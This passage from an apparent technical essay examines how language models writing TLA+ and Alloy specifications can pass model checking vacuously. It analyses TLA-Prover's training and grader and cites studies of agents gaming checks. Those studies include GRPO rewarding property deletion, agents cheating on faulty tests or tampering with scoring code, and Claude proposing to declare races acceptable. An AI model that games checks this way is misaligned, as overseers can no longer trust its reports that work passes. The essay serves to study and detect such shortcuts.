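| Change the property to `Cardinality(holds) <= 2` | 9 | Still there, and now permitted |
| Check with one client | 3 | Still there, but it takes two clients to see it |
| Add the state constraint `holds = {}` | 4 | Still there, but TLC explores nothing after the first grant |
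| Delete the property from the configuration file | 9 | Still there, and TLC no longer looks for it |

The second edit also needs an idle step or a disabled deadlock check.

Finding the first edit requires an author to work out from the counterexample that the second client should have waited, while deleting a line from the configuration file requires no knowledge of locks. None of these edits is improper in itself. Engineers have good reasons to start with small constants and limit searches, and Specula's weaker property for MongoDB was correct, so a rule against such edits would also block legitimate work.

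A training signal that records only whether TLC passed can't tell the six apart. TLA-Prover's training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the mean reward, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose one attempt restores the guard, one deletes the property, and two still fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The repair and the deletion each get an A of +1, and the failures each get −1, so training reinforces the deletion as much as the repair. The more often the language model tries deletions, the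 more reinforcement they get.

Similar pressure can arise without any training. AI4FM lists a project that feeds errors back to a language model until its specification passes, to test whether the verifier's feedback can replace human repair. In a review of SysMoBench on the blog emptysqua.re, an engineer warned that an agent that can see how it is scored may write invariants that cannot fail, and might also tamper with the code that records the running system's behaviour so that the comparison with the logs succeeds.

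### How TLA-Prover grades and rewards designs

TLA-Prover is a language model with 20 billion parameters, trained to write TLA+ from English descriptions. Spencer and colleagues expected the simplest shortcut to be an invariant that is always true:

```
TypeOK  ==  TRUE
```

`TypeOK` is a common name for a type invariant, but this version is true in every state, so TLC accepts it for any design. Spencer and colleagues argue that this would not work in proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, where even a shortcut proof has to prove a non-trivial statement. In TLA+, whoever writes the design can also write the property, and Spencer and colleagues predict that a language model trained on TLC passes alone would readily learn to write properties like this one.

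To prevent it, they grade every output automatically:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The parser rejects the output |
| Silver | The output parses, but TLC can't load it, runs out of time or finds a violation |
| Gold | TLC completes its search and every invariant holds |
| Diamond | The output is Gold, and TLC finds a counterexample after a small change to the invariant |

For the last grade, the program chooses one of three mutations at random. It negates one of the top-level conditions joined by "and", reverses a comparison (= becomes ≠, or ≤ becomes ≥), or replaces a named constant with another of the same kind.

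Training started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and had two stages. In the first, the language model learned to imitate 1,053 examples, all graded Diamond. An earlier trained generator had written the candidates, and a separate language model had judged their quality.

The second stage used GRPO, which at first made no progress. When all four attempts at a task got the same low grade, every A was zero and the language model learned nothing. Spencer and colleagues solved this by training on repairs. They collected broken designs from earlier attempts, kept 42 pairs of broken and repaired versions that were neither hopeless nor nearly finished, and asked the language model to improve the broken one. The reward was

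$$r = 0.1\,[\text{Silver}] + 0.3\,[\text{Gold}] + 0.6\,[\text{Diamond}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the new version reaches that grade and the old one had not, and 0 otherwise. A repair that takes a design from Bronze to Diamond earns the full 1.0. The faulty lock server starts at Silver, so the most it can earn is 0.9.

These weights reduce the reward for an empty pass but do not eliminate it. Starting from Bronze, a design that stops at Gold because its invariant is always true earns 0.4. A design with a demanding invariant that TLC refutes earns 0.1, even if its only fault is one missing guard.

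### Results on 30 problems

Spencer and colleagues tested each version on 30 problems kept out of training, with one attempt per problem. For comparison, they trained a variant on 343 preference pairs, each with a better-graded and a worse-graded output.

| Version | Valid syntax | Passes TLC (Gold) | Passes the mutation test too (Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 4 | 0 | 0 |
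| After imitation | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| After imitation and preference pairs | 22 | 7 | 6 |
| After imitation and repair | 24 | 9 | 9 |

The training clearly taught the language model to write valid TLA+. The model trained on repair leads the preference variant by only two or three problems, too few to establish that repair is the better method. The paper describes its score of 9 of 30 (30%) as about 3.5 times the 8.6% from the group's earlier study, but the 8.6% is an average over 25 other language models on other problems.

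More attempts helped a little. The best of eight random attempts reached Diamond on 11 problems, or 13 when combined with the single attempt. Showing the language model TLC's error messages over three attempts didn't help, because it kept repeating the same mistakes. The feedback led to no additional repairs or empty passes, though a more capable language model might have found either.

Most of the Diamond designs follow one template, with a short initial condition, a few simple actions and a `TypeOK` that limits each variable to a set of values. Spencer and colleagues describe this as a memorized template that reliably earns a high reward. The template worked on two of the three problems in each of mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows. The language model solved none of the 12 problems on communication, concurrency, puzzles and transactions.

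The template is consistent with a language model learning whatever the grader accepts, but most of the training examples were of the same kind, so imitation could also explain it. The same group later used a stricter screen on TLA+-Bench, under which a pass that tests only a type invariant would not count as substantive.

Spencer and colleagues also repeated the imitation stage with less selective training data. The version trained on 4,210 examples graded Silver or better reached Diamond on two problems. The version trained on 1,890 examples graded Gold or better reached it on three, and the version trained on only the 1,053 Diamond examples reached it on four. They conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but each step in that comparison is a single problem, and the standard error of a score near 3 out of 30 is about 1.6 problems.

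### Designs that earn the top grade without moving

Gold and Diamond coincide in every version of TLA-Prover except the preference variant, which has seven Gold designs and six Diamond ones. On their summary page, Spencer and colleagues state that the two coincide at every checkpoint, and they take this as a sign that TLA-Prover never falls back on trivial properties. Even in the other versions, the agreement is weak evidence for this, because one of the three mutations always produces a violation.

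If TLC has accepted an invariant, the invariant's negation is false in the initial state, so TLC reports a violation before the design takes a step. The negation of mutual exclusion on the lock server fails this way. So does the negation of `TypeOK == TRUE`, which is `FALSE`, although the paper states that no mutation of `TRUE` produces a state that TLC would reject. The program did fail one of the preference variant's designs, perhaps because it picked a mutation that left the invariant unchanged.

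The other two mutations often have the same effect. Reversing the comparison in mutual exclusion gives `Cardinality(holds) >= 1`, which is false at the start because nobody holds the lock. In the paper's example, the mutation changes `count \in 0..N` to `count \in 1..N`. If the counter starts at 0, the mutated property fails immediately, even if the counter never changes.

A design that does nothing can therefore earn Diamond. The paper prints a typical bad output, in which a variable starts at 0 and never changes, and `TypeOK` is `TRUE`. Suppose the author replaces only the invariant:

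```
Init    ==  v = 0
Next    ==  v' = v
TypeOK  ==  v \in 0..2
```

TLC accepts this design, and it rejects the negated invariant in the initial state. The grade is Diamond, although `v` never moves.

Three of the six edits to the lock server change the TLA+ module itself: the correct guard, the guard that disables Grant, and the property that allows two holders. If the guard that disables Grant is combined with an idle step, all three edits take the design from Silver to Diamond and earn a reward of 0.9. Under this reward, a language model doesn't need to write `TypeOK == TRUE`, because a sensible-looking invariant on an empty design earns more.

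In the released version of the grader, Diamond also requires a non-trivial invariant and at least one distinct state, according to EricSpencer00's model page, *ChatTLA-20b (v15)*. The first condition may catch `TRUE`. The second excludes only designs with no initial state, since a design that never moves still has one state. Requiring at least two states would catch the example above, but not a broken HourClock whose hour never changes, because that clock has 12 initial states.

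A better rule would count a mutation only if the altered invariant is still true in every initial state. TLC then has to take at least one step to find a violation. On the lock server, changing "at most one holder" to "at most zero holders" meets this condition. In the earlier tests, this change exposed a Grant that never happens.

The released language model's standard prompt creates a different problem because it specifies a configuration that lists `TypeOK` as the invariant. For the lock server, a typical `TypeOK` would require `waiting` and `holds` to be sets of clients. The server that lends one lock to two clients satisfies this in all nine of its states. If the grader relied on that configuration, this faulty server would pass without any edit, because TLC would not check mutual exclusion.

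Spencer and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that the mutation test blocks tautologies but misses non-trivial invariants that ignore the protocol's interesting behaviour. They suggest mutations that strengthen the invariant or remove states. They also point out that their test set is small and that TLA-Prover is weak on protocols with several rounds and types of message. They advise users to treat its designs as first drafts, run a mutation test after every pass, and have a person review the result.

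### Whether training has produced the predicted exploit

No training run in the paper used a TLC pass as the only reward. The repair stage gives its largest reward for Diamond, and the preference pairs rank Diamond above all other results. The claim that a language model would learn to write `TypeOK == TRUE` is therefore a prediction. A direct test would repeat the repair stage with no reward for Diamond and count how many of the resulting Gold designs have empty invariants.

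The sizes of the training sets are indirect evidence that weak invariants were common among the candidates before any training that rewarded TLC passes could have encouraged them. If the set of 1,890 examples graded Gold or better includes all 1,053 Diamond examples, the other 837 (44%) passed TLC but not the mutation test. Other filters, such as the removal of duplicates, may account for some of the gap.

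The release page lists five designs from the version after imitation that passed TLC and four that reached Diamond, while the paper lists four of each. EricSpencer00 had trained three earlier versions on preferences, and the page reports that none of their 484 designs reached Diamond. One of those versions had passed TLC on 5 of 20 problems, with trivial invariants counted as passes. This looks like the predicted exploit, but the page doesn't list how many of the 484 designs passed TLC. If most of them had invalid syntax, the lack of Diamond results is little evidence about their invariants.

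The paper and the release page are hard to reconcile in other ways. Both report nine Diamond designs for the final version, but the paper describes a single attempt per problem and reports 80% valid syntax, while the page describes up to three attempts with TLC's feedback and reports 30% valid syntax.

A later version comes closer to being selected on passes alone. *chattla-20b* (EricSpencer00) describes an automatic loop that collected the language model's failures, trained it to repair them, and tested the result on the same 30 problems. A new version replaced the old one only if more of its designs passed TLC. Eight rounds scored 5, 10, 8, 5, 12, 11, 9 and 9, and the version with 12 became the new release. Nobody ran the mutation test on it, so we don't know how many of the 12 designs are empty. The improvement may be luck, since the score of a version that solves 30% of such problems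 would vary by about 2.5 problems from one test to the next.

EricSpencer00 reports in *chattla-w4dg-120b* that the project's largest language model, with 120 billion parameters, was trained on about 5,010 designs that TLC had accepted. It solved 16 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts each. Of 990 attempts, 13.6% passed, and TLC found a violation or a deadlock in about 2%. EricSpencer00 interprets the 2% as the share of attempts that described the system incorrectly. That is right only if all the passing designs are correct, and an over-constrained design would pass despite being incorrect.

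Another version, EricSpencer00's *chattla-v2-sft2*, applied stricter tests before training. Its 260 training examples had all passed a vacuity check and a series of mutation tests. The resulting language model solved 2 of 30 problems within four attempts, too few to tell whether the filter led to designs with more content.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Since direct evidence about design models is thin, results from neighbouring areas are useful, with some care about what they measured.

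*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies programs that run an AI agent repeatedly until a check accepts its work. It borrows the term "vacuity" from model checking and calls a check vacuous if it passes when the work is missing or empty. One task asked an agent to fix a ledger that didn't balance. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass the check by deleting everything. The instructions forbade this, but the check didn't test for it.

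Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the checks for a catalogue of 69 such tasks that had already passed review, after testing 57 of the tasks with deliberately damaged work. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but their breakdown doesn't support that. In 34 cases the check accepted bad work, in two it rejected good work, and in 11 it reported bad work as a failure of the check itself.

A follow-up experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues is more relevant to TLA-Prover. After the repairs, the checks rejected all 171 damaged files of the original kinds, which were empty or contained only filler. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content, such as a document with every required heading and no text. The same checks accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%). A perfect score on a fixed set of mutations may therefore show only that someone has fixed the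 weaknesses those mutations reveal. Diamond also relies on a fixed set, so training a language model against it rewards the model for passing those particular mutation tests.

The 23.3% figure describes one team's checks and files that the team had deliberately damaged. It doesn't measure how often agents hand in empty work, and it doesn't apply to design models.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to say so if the task couldn't be completed. In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated by submitting code written to satisfy the faulty test.

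When the instructions included one sentence saying that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The first group worked alone and the second had been told they were in a team, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

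These rates probably overstate the risk for a typical design, because Vaid made an honest pass impossible. The faulty lock server has an honest repair, which a capable language model should find easily. The experiment is closer to practice when the requirement is wrong or the language model can't find the repair. In those situations, an instruction to continue until TLC reports no error resembles the sentence about acceptance. A shared repository of specifications that passed with empty invariants could have the same effect as the teammate's example, though nobody in this study tested the instruction or the repository with TLA+.

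Code that returns the expected answer for one particular test is plainly a cheat, but weakening an invariant or reducing the number of clients may be an honest revision. A language model could therefore make such a change without any sign that it is breaking a rule, and a reviewer would have more trouble recognizing it as a cheat.

Newer language models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate in the test.

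Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with a scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Disabling Grant to satisfy mutual exclusion is a similar shortcut, but the averages don't show how often any of these language models would take it. The order of the language models may not hold for this shortcut either. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The study's researchers noted that a low rate can also mean that a language model couldn't make the cheat work.

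## Published specifications written with language models

Researchers chose the tasks in the benchmarks and training runs described so far, but people also use language models to write design models for their own projects, and some publish them. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+ and Alloy, looked at some of the published ones in March 2026 in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. He reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude", and infers that people had always been interested in formal methods but lacked the skills.

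The 4% comes from a word search, so it is only a rough estimate of how many of these files a language model wrote. The search misses generated designs that don't mention a language model, and it can include files that mention Claude even if a person wrote most of them.

### An import rule and two assertions

Wayne's case study is a project with generated designs in both Alloy and TLA+. The Alloy file describes computers that share snapshots of threat intelligence, and a policy that either allows or forbids importing unsigned snapshots. Let U mean "the policy allows unsigned imports" and S mean "the snapshot is signed". The file defines a predicate, `canImport`, and checks two assertions:

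$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{canImport} &= U \lor S\\
\text{UnsignedImportMustBeDenied} &:\ (\lnot U \land \lnot S) \Rightarrow \lnot\,\text{canImport}\\
\text{SignedImportMayBeAccepted} &:\ S \Rightarrow \text{canImport}
\end{aligned}
$$

| U | S | canImport | UnsignedImportMustBeDenied | SignedImportMayBeAccepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | True | True |
| No | Yes | Yes | True | True |
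| Yes | No | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | True | True |

Every pair of a policy and a snapshot belongs to one of these four rows, and both assertions are true in all four, so no set of policies and snapshots can violate either assertion at any scope.

The file didn't compile because it used Alloy's Boolean values without importing the module that defines them. Wayne concludes that the author never ran it. With the import added, both checks would pass, and a reader could take this as evidence that the design handles unsigned snapshots safely.

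When we write out the definition of `canImport`, UnsignedImportMustBeDenied becomes "if neither U nor S, then not (U or S)", which is true whatever U and S mean. Simple vacuity detection, which replaces one part of an assertion at a time, would not expose this, because the check fails if we drop either condition or replace the conclusion with "false".

The assertions could still catch a mistake in the definition. If the author had typed "and" instead of "or" in `canImport`, SignedImportMayBeAccepted would fail for a signed snapshot under a strict policy. But neither assertion constrains the third row, so both would still pass if the author had forgotten the policy and defined `canImport` as just S.

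The file could support a better check. Each snapshot has a set of signatures and a flag marking it as signed, but nothing connects the two. If someone checked that every snapshot a strict policy lets in has at least one signature, Alloy would return a snapshot that is marked as signed but has no signatures.

### Detecting and blocking in one step

The TLA+ fragment that Wayne quotes concerns a filter that should block malicious data. Without the lines about other variables, it reads:

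```
GadgetPayload     ==  /\ gadgetDetected' = TRUE
                      /\ decision' = "block"

NoExploitAllowed  ==  gadgetDetected => decision = "block"
```

`NoExploitAllowed` is violated only when the flag is on and the decision isn't "block". GadgetPayload can't cause this, because it turns the flag on and sets the decision to "block" in the same step. Another action could violate the property by turning on the flag alone or changing the decision later, so the property isn't a tautology like the Alloy assertions. But if only GadgetPayload turns the flag on, and no action changes the decision while it is on, the property only repeats what GadgetPayload does.

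`NoExploitAllowed` would fail if the author forgot to update `decision`. It can't detect a race between detecting the data and blocking it, because the design does both in one step. In a real system, one component might scan the data while another delivers it. To test for this race, the author would have to model scanning, blocking and delivery as separate actions, then check that the system never delivers malicious data.

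### Obvious and subtle properties

Wayne calls properties like these "obvious", because they fail when someone leaves out a guard or forgets to update a variable. "Subtle" properties fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism, or steps far apart, and he considers them the main reason to use formal methods. He says almost every specification written by AI has only obvious properties.

YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), an automatic summary of Wayne's interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, gives a good example of a subtle property, which is broken only by a combination of actions that each look reasonable alone. On a trading platform, an item should change owners only if the new owner has accepted an offer from the current owner. Alice offers a stick to Bob, then to Carol, who accepts. Bob then accepts Alice's old offer, and the stick moves from Carol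 to Bob although Carol never offered it to anyone. TLC found the violation within 53 states.

The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. Mutual exclusion on the lock server can fail because of a missing guard, the cause Wayne considers typical when an obvious property fails, but the failure takes two clients and four steps. The important difference is whether a property depends on several actions together or only restates one of them.

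Wayne relates this to the strength of a property. In *Some tests are stronger than others* (2023), he explains that a weak property adds nothing once a stronger one has passed, but it can help to locate a mistake. If a strong test fails along with only one of a thousand weaker tests, the weaker test that failed shows where to look.

Wayne's *Some thoughts on good spec properties* recommends properties that describe an actual failure, concern the system's external state, and cover many narrower properties. `NoExploitAllowed` meets these criteria poorly because it compares two internal variables. "The system never delivers malicious data" meets all three better.

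### How far the case study goes

One project is enough to show that such specifications exist, but not how common they are. Wayne doesn't explain how he picked this project, and "almost every" is an experienced consultant's impression, not a count. An estimate would require running a random sample of generated designs and testing whether each one's properties can fail.

It would also require a comparison with designs written by people, who write weak checks too. For instance, more than a quarter of the configuration files in TLA+-Bench list no property to check.

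Wayne also gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, who had written about using language models to specify parts of Microsoft's Azure cloud, later generated a specification with a much more demanding property, `NoStaleStrictRead`. When a client reads a piece of data, it must get a version at least as new as every version committed before the read. A run that commits versions 1 and 2 and then reads version 1 would violate this property. Wayne offers two explanations for the better result: the system already had a complete specification in another language, P, and Huang was an expert.

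Even this property needs a witness. It applies only to read events, so it passes on a design in which nobody ever reads anything.

Wayne also describes a session in which he and a client tried and failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, or a good property about steps, even with explicit instructions. He doesn't know whether the cause is a lack of training data or the difficulty of such properties. This is a different weakness from the liveness failures in SysMoBench, where the properties were supplied and the designs violated them.

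He warned that the whole article might be "laughably obsolete by June". According to YouTube Summaries, his assessment in the July interview was still based on the March tests, so it doesn't show whether the warning came true.

### Why experts get more out of the same tools

Nine months before the case study, Wayne was much more enthusiastic. *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025) describes experiments in which Claude 3.7 fixed syntax errors, explained error traces of more than 20 steps, added the tedious clauses that list unchanged variables, and translated precise English descriptions of properties into TLA+. He called language models an "immense specification force multiplier".

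The two essays are compatible. When Wayne asked Claude in 2025 to come up with properties itself, almost everything it suggested was trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to the implementation. An expert can supply the missing property and let the language model translate it, but a beginner may not notice that anything is missing.

Wayne is unsure how much expertise the tools replace. He writes that cutting the practice someone needs from 80 hours to 20 would be a large gain, but that the tools might only cut it to 75. In July he guessed that AI was raising the use of formal methods from perhaps 0.1% to 0.3%. If that is right, about two thirds of users are newcomers, and experts' results are a poor guide to what most people will get. Wayne acknowledges in both essays that he earns part of his living by teaching these skills.

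The 2025 essay also reports that after TLC found a race condition, Claude often proposed declaring the race acceptable or adding a constraint that races don't happen. Both edits turn the failure into an empty pass, the first by weakening the property and the second by over-constraining the design.

Whether an edit repairs a specification can depend on the system. Adding `holds = {}` to Grant repairs the lock server, because a single server keeps track of who holds the lock. If several machines grant locks without communicating, the same line assumes that each machine has access to the others' grants. TLC would accept the line in both cases. Wayne suggested that Claude might stop proposing such edits if it had a design document stating that the processes can't coordinate, but he had not tested this.

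### Field reports since March

Baris Erdem's *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Wayne's view. It describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a TLA+ design from source code and recorded runs. Erdem supplied no properties and tried the tool on a known, unfixed bug in the database etcd.

The bug concerns leases, which expire unless the client keeps renewing them. A client can revoke its lease and afterwards still receive an old message confirming that the lease is alive. In the recorded runs, the revocation returned at revision 3 of the database, and then a confirmation stamped with revision 2 arrived. Claude wrote this condition as an invariant:

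```
channel_state = 2 /\ lease_state = 2  =>  buffered_revision >= revision
```

The property requires that if the client has received the confirmation and the lease is revoked, the confirmation can't be older than the current revision. TLC found a six-step counterexample in 55 states.

This is not an obvious property in Wayne's sense, because breaking it takes several steps and a delayed message. However, the recordings already contained the violation, and the tool requires its designs to allow every recorded run. Once Claude had written the invariant, TLC was bound to refute it if the design met that requirement. Erdem also gave Claude the recordings with neutral event names and no mention of TLA+ or bugs, and Claude still pointed out the anomaly. Claude therefore found the violation by reading the recordings, and the model checker confirmed it.

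The invariant may also be too strong. Suppose the client receives the confirmation at revision 2 and then revokes the lease, which raises the revision to 3. Nothing has gone wrong, but the resulting state violates the formula unless the rest of the design excludes this order. A property about the step in which the confirmation arrives would distinguish the two cases, but this is one of the kinds of property that Wayne and his client couldn't get from Claude.

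Erdem describes the result as "one case, not a corpus" and notes that Claude knew etcd's interface from training. In a test in the other direction, the tool examined a counter that Erdem had written to be correct. TLC explored 485,401 states and found no violation of the six invariants Claude had proposed. A design that did nothing would not have reached that many states, but the invariants might still have been unable to catch a mistake. Deliberately breaking the counter and rerunning the tool would have tested that.

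The forum thread *Alloy caught what we missed!* describes a project in which a signed attestation must back every grant or revocation of a permission. Its author, who has little experience with Alloy, had an AI system draft a model of the design. Alloy found that a single attestation could back both a grant and a revocation, a possibility that a review of the written description had dismissed. The author added an invariant to forbid this and kept the version without it as a "buggy twin", which the project's checks must reject.

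Other forum members then found weaknesses in the Alloy file. One asked about a fact that repeated a constraint from a declaration and was meant to catch mistakes in later edits. The author realized that it would hide them instead, because if someone accidentally weakened the declaration, the fact would silently restore the constraint. The revised file uses an assertion instead. It also has Alloy check that each step preserves the new invariant, which the earlier version had built into its rules. The author thanked the reviewer for the layer of review that the AI-driven process "can't generate for itself".

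*A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development* describes larger-scale use at a company that builds distributed systems meant never to fail. Agents write all the specifications, including the Alloy models, and people review the resulting evidence. The engineer who wrote it says that adding Alloy measurably helped to find defects in the specifications but had no measurable effect on the quality of generated code. The report gives no figures and doesn't mention how often checks passed vacuously.

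### Guidance for checking agents' work

Some tool makers now address empty passes directly. Quint is a specification language related to TLA+, with a syntax closer to that of programming languages. Widder and Moreira, in *Towards a Solution for Cognitive Debt*, use it to describe a network of cash machines that should never pay out more than an account's initial balance. A system that never pays out anything also meets this requirement, so they recommend witnesses, which Quint users write as negated invariants, like the deliberately false properties for TLC. For the cash machines, the invariant is that nobody has withdrawn any money, and Quint refutes it with a run in which Bob withdraws 88.

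Quint can also count how often a witness occurs. Someone withdrew money in 720 of 10,000 random runs. In the other 9,280, the overdraft property passed because there was no withdrawal to check.

Widder and Moreira write that without a witness, the overdraft property would be meaningless. That is too strong for random simulation, which may miss a rare event. If a situation occurs in one run out of 10,000 on average, a batch of 10,000 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. Not every withdrawal exercises the dangerous case, so they also write a scenario in which two machines each try to withdraw 80 from Alice's balance of 100. One request should succeed and leave her with 20. Quint's developers replay such witnesses and scenarios against the real code.

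*TLA+ Workbench*, by younes-io, gives agents written instructions for TLA+ that include rules against "vacuous success". Before an agent reports a pass, it must show that the design can take at least one step that changes something, list every search constraint with the behaviour it excludes, and reject tautological or trivially weakened properties. If any of these checks is inconclusive, the agent must report "inconclusive coverage" instead. The deadlock check stays on by default.

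These rules would catch the TLA+-Bench designs that never left their initial state. They could miss a lock server that never grants the lock, because clients can still request it and so change the state. Action coverage would show that the Grant action never occurs, and Glama lists a TLA+ server for agents with a command that reports this coverage. An agent has to recognize tautologies to reject them, and younes-io reports no test of how reliably agents do so.

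The same instructions call for a ledger that matches each requirement to an invariant, a temporal property, a guard or the note "not modeled yet". The ledger exposes requirements that nobody has formalized, but not formulas that can't fail. A ledger for Wayne's Alloy example would list "unsigned imports must be denied" beside UnsignedImportMustBeDenied, and the entry would look complete even though that formula can't fail.
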